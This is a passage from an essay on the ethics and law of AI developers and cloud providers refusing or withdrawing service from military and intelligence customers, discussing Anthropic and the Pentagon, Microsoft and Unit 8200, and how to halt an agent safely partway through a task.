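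This reply is most persuasive when the developer operates the service, because its own engineers would choose how to find a target and run the system that finds it. It is weaker when the developer has handed over a model for soldiers to operate. The developer is then objecting to what other people do with its product, which is closer to the veto that Thayer complains about. It needs another argument, such as Anthropic's claim that its model was not reliable enough for the job.

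The effect of a refusal also depends on how many suppliers there are. One doctor's refusal does not stop an execution, but if only three companies could build a suitable model and all of them refused, they would in effect be deciding military policy. The government could still adapt an open-weight model or build its own, and Congress could pass a law compelling companies to help. The Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to give some defence orders priority, but no court has decided whether that power extends to forcing a developer to remove its safeguards.

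The argument from elections is harder to apply when the people affected cannot vote. Israelis elect the government that Unit 8200 serves, but the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit reportedly stored do not. Berger doubts that either the security services or the courts will reliably restrain surveillance in wartime, so he sees a role for technology companies. He also questions how well placed the companies are to judge these programmes. He thinks their responsibility includes not interfering with lawful and justified programmes, and that they should publish clear rules on what customers may do.

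### Stopping partway

A customer that depends on a developer can suffer badly if the service stops without notice. Berger argues that a company that stores a security agency's data must be extremely cautious about cutting off access. If companies often cut off access in this way, governments may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

Unit 8200 appears to have avoided this problem. Military officials told Israeli newspapers that the unit had expected Microsoft's decision and backed up its data beforehand. They also said that the army's operations did not suffer. These officials had an interest in playing down the damage. If they were right, Microsoft ended its own part in the programme but the surveillance continued, and the company lost whatever influence it had over the unit's use of its cloud.

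The US government also needed time to replace a supplier. In the announcement that called Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months to allow "a seamless transition". President Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was not helpful during that period. A contract can make such a transition easier by setting a notice period and a process for returning the customer's data. It should also let the developer stop at once if continuing would be a crime.

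Stopping an agent halfway through a task also needs planning. Suppose the developer's agent has taken some of a hospital's systems offline to repair them when the developer discovers that the customer forged the hospital's permission. The developer has to stop the unauthorised work, but switching the agent off immediately could leave the systems down and delay operations. The safest course is to call the hospital, explain what has happened and ask whether it wants the agent to restore the systems first. The developer can do this only if it found out whom to call before the work began.
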